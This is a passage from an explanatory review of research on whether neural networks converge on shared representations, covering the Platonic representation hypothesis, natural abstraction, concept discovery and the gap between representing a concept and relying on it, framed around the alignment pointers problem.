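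The link with capability also appears to have weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. When they measured capability by reasoning and knowledge tests, the original study's trend line predicted recent models' agreement with the vision model DINOv2 worse than a simple average would have. Its predictions were somewhat better when they measured capability by ordinary language prediction, although recent models are close to the maximum score on some of those measures.

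Two later studies dispute how to describe what the models share:

- You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that join all the items together. After correcting for chance, they found that more capable models increasingly chose the same links. The trend flattened as they required the lengths of the links to match more closely. They concluded that models converge on which items are related, across the whole collection as well as locally, but much less on distances.
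- Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the links the trees shared simply joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure mostly repeats the local one. They also showed that Gröger and colleagues' correction can itself remove a global trend, because it corrects the best score over all layers. For one family of language models, it changed a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction.

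Shi and colleagues therefore consider global convergence an open question. They also think the change of scale explains at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found in larger collections, since ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items but less than a millionth of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues agree that the larger test is finer, but argue that a truly shared representation should pass it.

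Coarse agreement between models trained on different kinds of data may be enough for an agent that has to find a strawberry to tell fruit from furniture. It is less reassuring when the agent must tell a strawberry from a convincing plastic copy, or one strawberry from another, because these models agree least on fine distinctions within a category.

### What the networks converge on

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between networks' representations overwhelming, but acknowledges that there is no consensus about what they converge to. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, they converge to a shared representation of the world behind the pictures and captions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence alone doesn't establish this, because of an old philosophical difficulty called the disjunction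 problem. If both strawberries and good plastic copies activate a feature, it could represent strawberries or anything that looks like one. Finding the same feature in a second network doesn't settle which, because that network may have learned from the same sort of photographs.

Another objection is that people have already shaped the data. *An Ontology of Representations*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that current systems converge on the statistics of the human-scale world, as people's instruments and theories present it. Such convergence would help an agent understand what people mean, but it would give less reason to expect that an agent that learned from physics alone would form the same concepts.

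Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found that different language models represent numbers with features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10. These are factors of ten, the base in which people usually write numbers, so the features may reflect that convention more than arithmetic in general. The features don't guarantee that a simple linear test can recover a remainder, such as whether a number is odd, from the model's representation. They found that this depends on the data, the architecture, the training algorithm and how the model splits text into pieces. Models can learn a representation that allows it either from the contexts in which numbers appear in ordinary text or from practice at adding longer numbers.

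Biologists call it convergent evolution when species with very different ancestors become similar because they face similar demands, as sharks and dolphins did in shape. The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post, suggests that shared concepts often arise in this way, and that this is more likely than the natural abstraction hypothesis. On this view, convergence can be real and useful but disappear when the architecture or the training changes. That would be a problem for a designer who tested a pointer on one generation of models and relied on it in the next.

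Evidence from brains is harder to interpret. If capable networks and people represent the same reality, whatever makes networks' representations similar to one another should also make them similar to those in brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes testing this with model size, competence and training on several kinds of data. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) reports that a few dimensions capture the linear match between language models and the brain activity of people listening to natural speech. But Gröger and colleagues warn that fitting brain data with very many variables can inflate alignment scores and may fail to identify the models most like brains.

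Hardly any of these comparisons involve the kind of system the pointers problem is about. According to the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), convergence is largely unexplored in models that predict the results of actions. An agent's world model has to make such predictions, and acting also separates a valued thing from its proxies.

### Looking for natural concepts inside a network

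Similarity scores compare whole representations and don't identify particular concepts. Kirchner has made the most direct attempt so far to apply a formal theory of concepts to trained networks, using the theory of condensation to score sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis. In one of the smaller experiments in *Elementary Condensation*, he trained a four-layer language model on the three-word example, in which a coin flip determines whether the topic is animals or tools. A weighted sum of the network's internal activity gave the topic every time.

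To calculate a score, Kirchner also had to decide which words the topic feature was about. Mutual information, which measures what a feature is evidence of, correctly identified all three words. A more common method in interpretability research is to delete the feature and see which predictions get worse. Deletion measures what the network uses the feature for, so here it would identify only words 2 and 3, because the network predicts word 1 before it has read anything that could indicate the topic.

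The results on real text were more limited. For openings of children's stories, the autoencoder's best feature detected "once upon a time there was a", which gives information about every word in the opening. For random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner doesn't conclude that ordinary text lacks shared concepts, because he had used positions in the passage as the given variables, and the fifth word of one random passage has little in common with the fifth word of another. The choice of parts, which both natural latents and condensation leave open, therefore affects real measurements too. To test whether good encodings agree, Kirchner suggests training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their best concepts.

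*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tries to recover the high-level variables that a network computes with, without a list of human concepts to look for. In a small network trained on a divisibility task, one recovered factor had a correlation of 0.80 with a concept from the task. Two other concepts had correlations of 0.55 and 0.32, compared with at most 0.14 for control concepts. A low correlation is hard to interpret, because the network may solve the problem another way, perhaps with a rule of thumb that works only for numbers up to a million.

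This modestly supports natural abstraction, since the method found some human concepts without being given them. But none of these studies measured the mediation and redundancy errors of a trained network's concepts, or compared them with how easily the network could extract the concepts.

### Representing a concept without using it

The results on shortcuts and convergence need not conflict, because a network can represent the intended concept and still base its output on something easier. Suppose a network has one internal variable for the bird, +1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, and another for the background, +1 for water and −1 for land. Its output is the bird variable plus twice the background variable. For a water bird on land, this gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a land bird. A researcher could still read the correct answer from the first variable.

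A second network could have the same two variables but give double weight to the bird. The two networks would then disagree about every picture in which the bird and the background conflicted. No measure of representational similarity that compares their internal variables could detect that disagreement, because the variables would be identical.

Something similar seems to happen in real image classifiers. Hermann and colleagues list several remedies, including a 2022 method by Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that retraining only a network's last layer was enough to make it robust to spurious correlations. The earlier layers didn't change, so they must already have contained enough information about the intended feature. The original last layer had given too much weight to the shortcut.

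*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) looked for the same gap in 16 language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using 800 reasoning problems. The models' representations were most alike on the problems where their reasoning failed. According to the paper, hard problems spread a model's attention thinly over the text, which makes the representations more uniform whatever strategy the model has learned. The similarity also collapsed once the models began writing their answers. The models' representations had information in common about whether an answer was correct, but this information had no causal role in producing the answer.

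Convergence therefore makes a designer more likely to find the intended concept in an agent's model, but it does little to make the agent's decisions depend on that concept. They could depend instead on any easier feature that gave the same results in training.

Researchers can test what a network's decisions depend on by intervening on it. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* calls for experiments that change a recovered factor and check whether the network's behaviour changes too. If an agent were guarding a strawberry, researchers could change its internal variable for the fruit, leave its prediction of the camera's picture unchanged, and see whether it chose a different plan. If the plan stayed the same, the agent was probably protecting the picture. The researchers would first need to tell the two variables apart, using cases where the picture didn't match the fruit.
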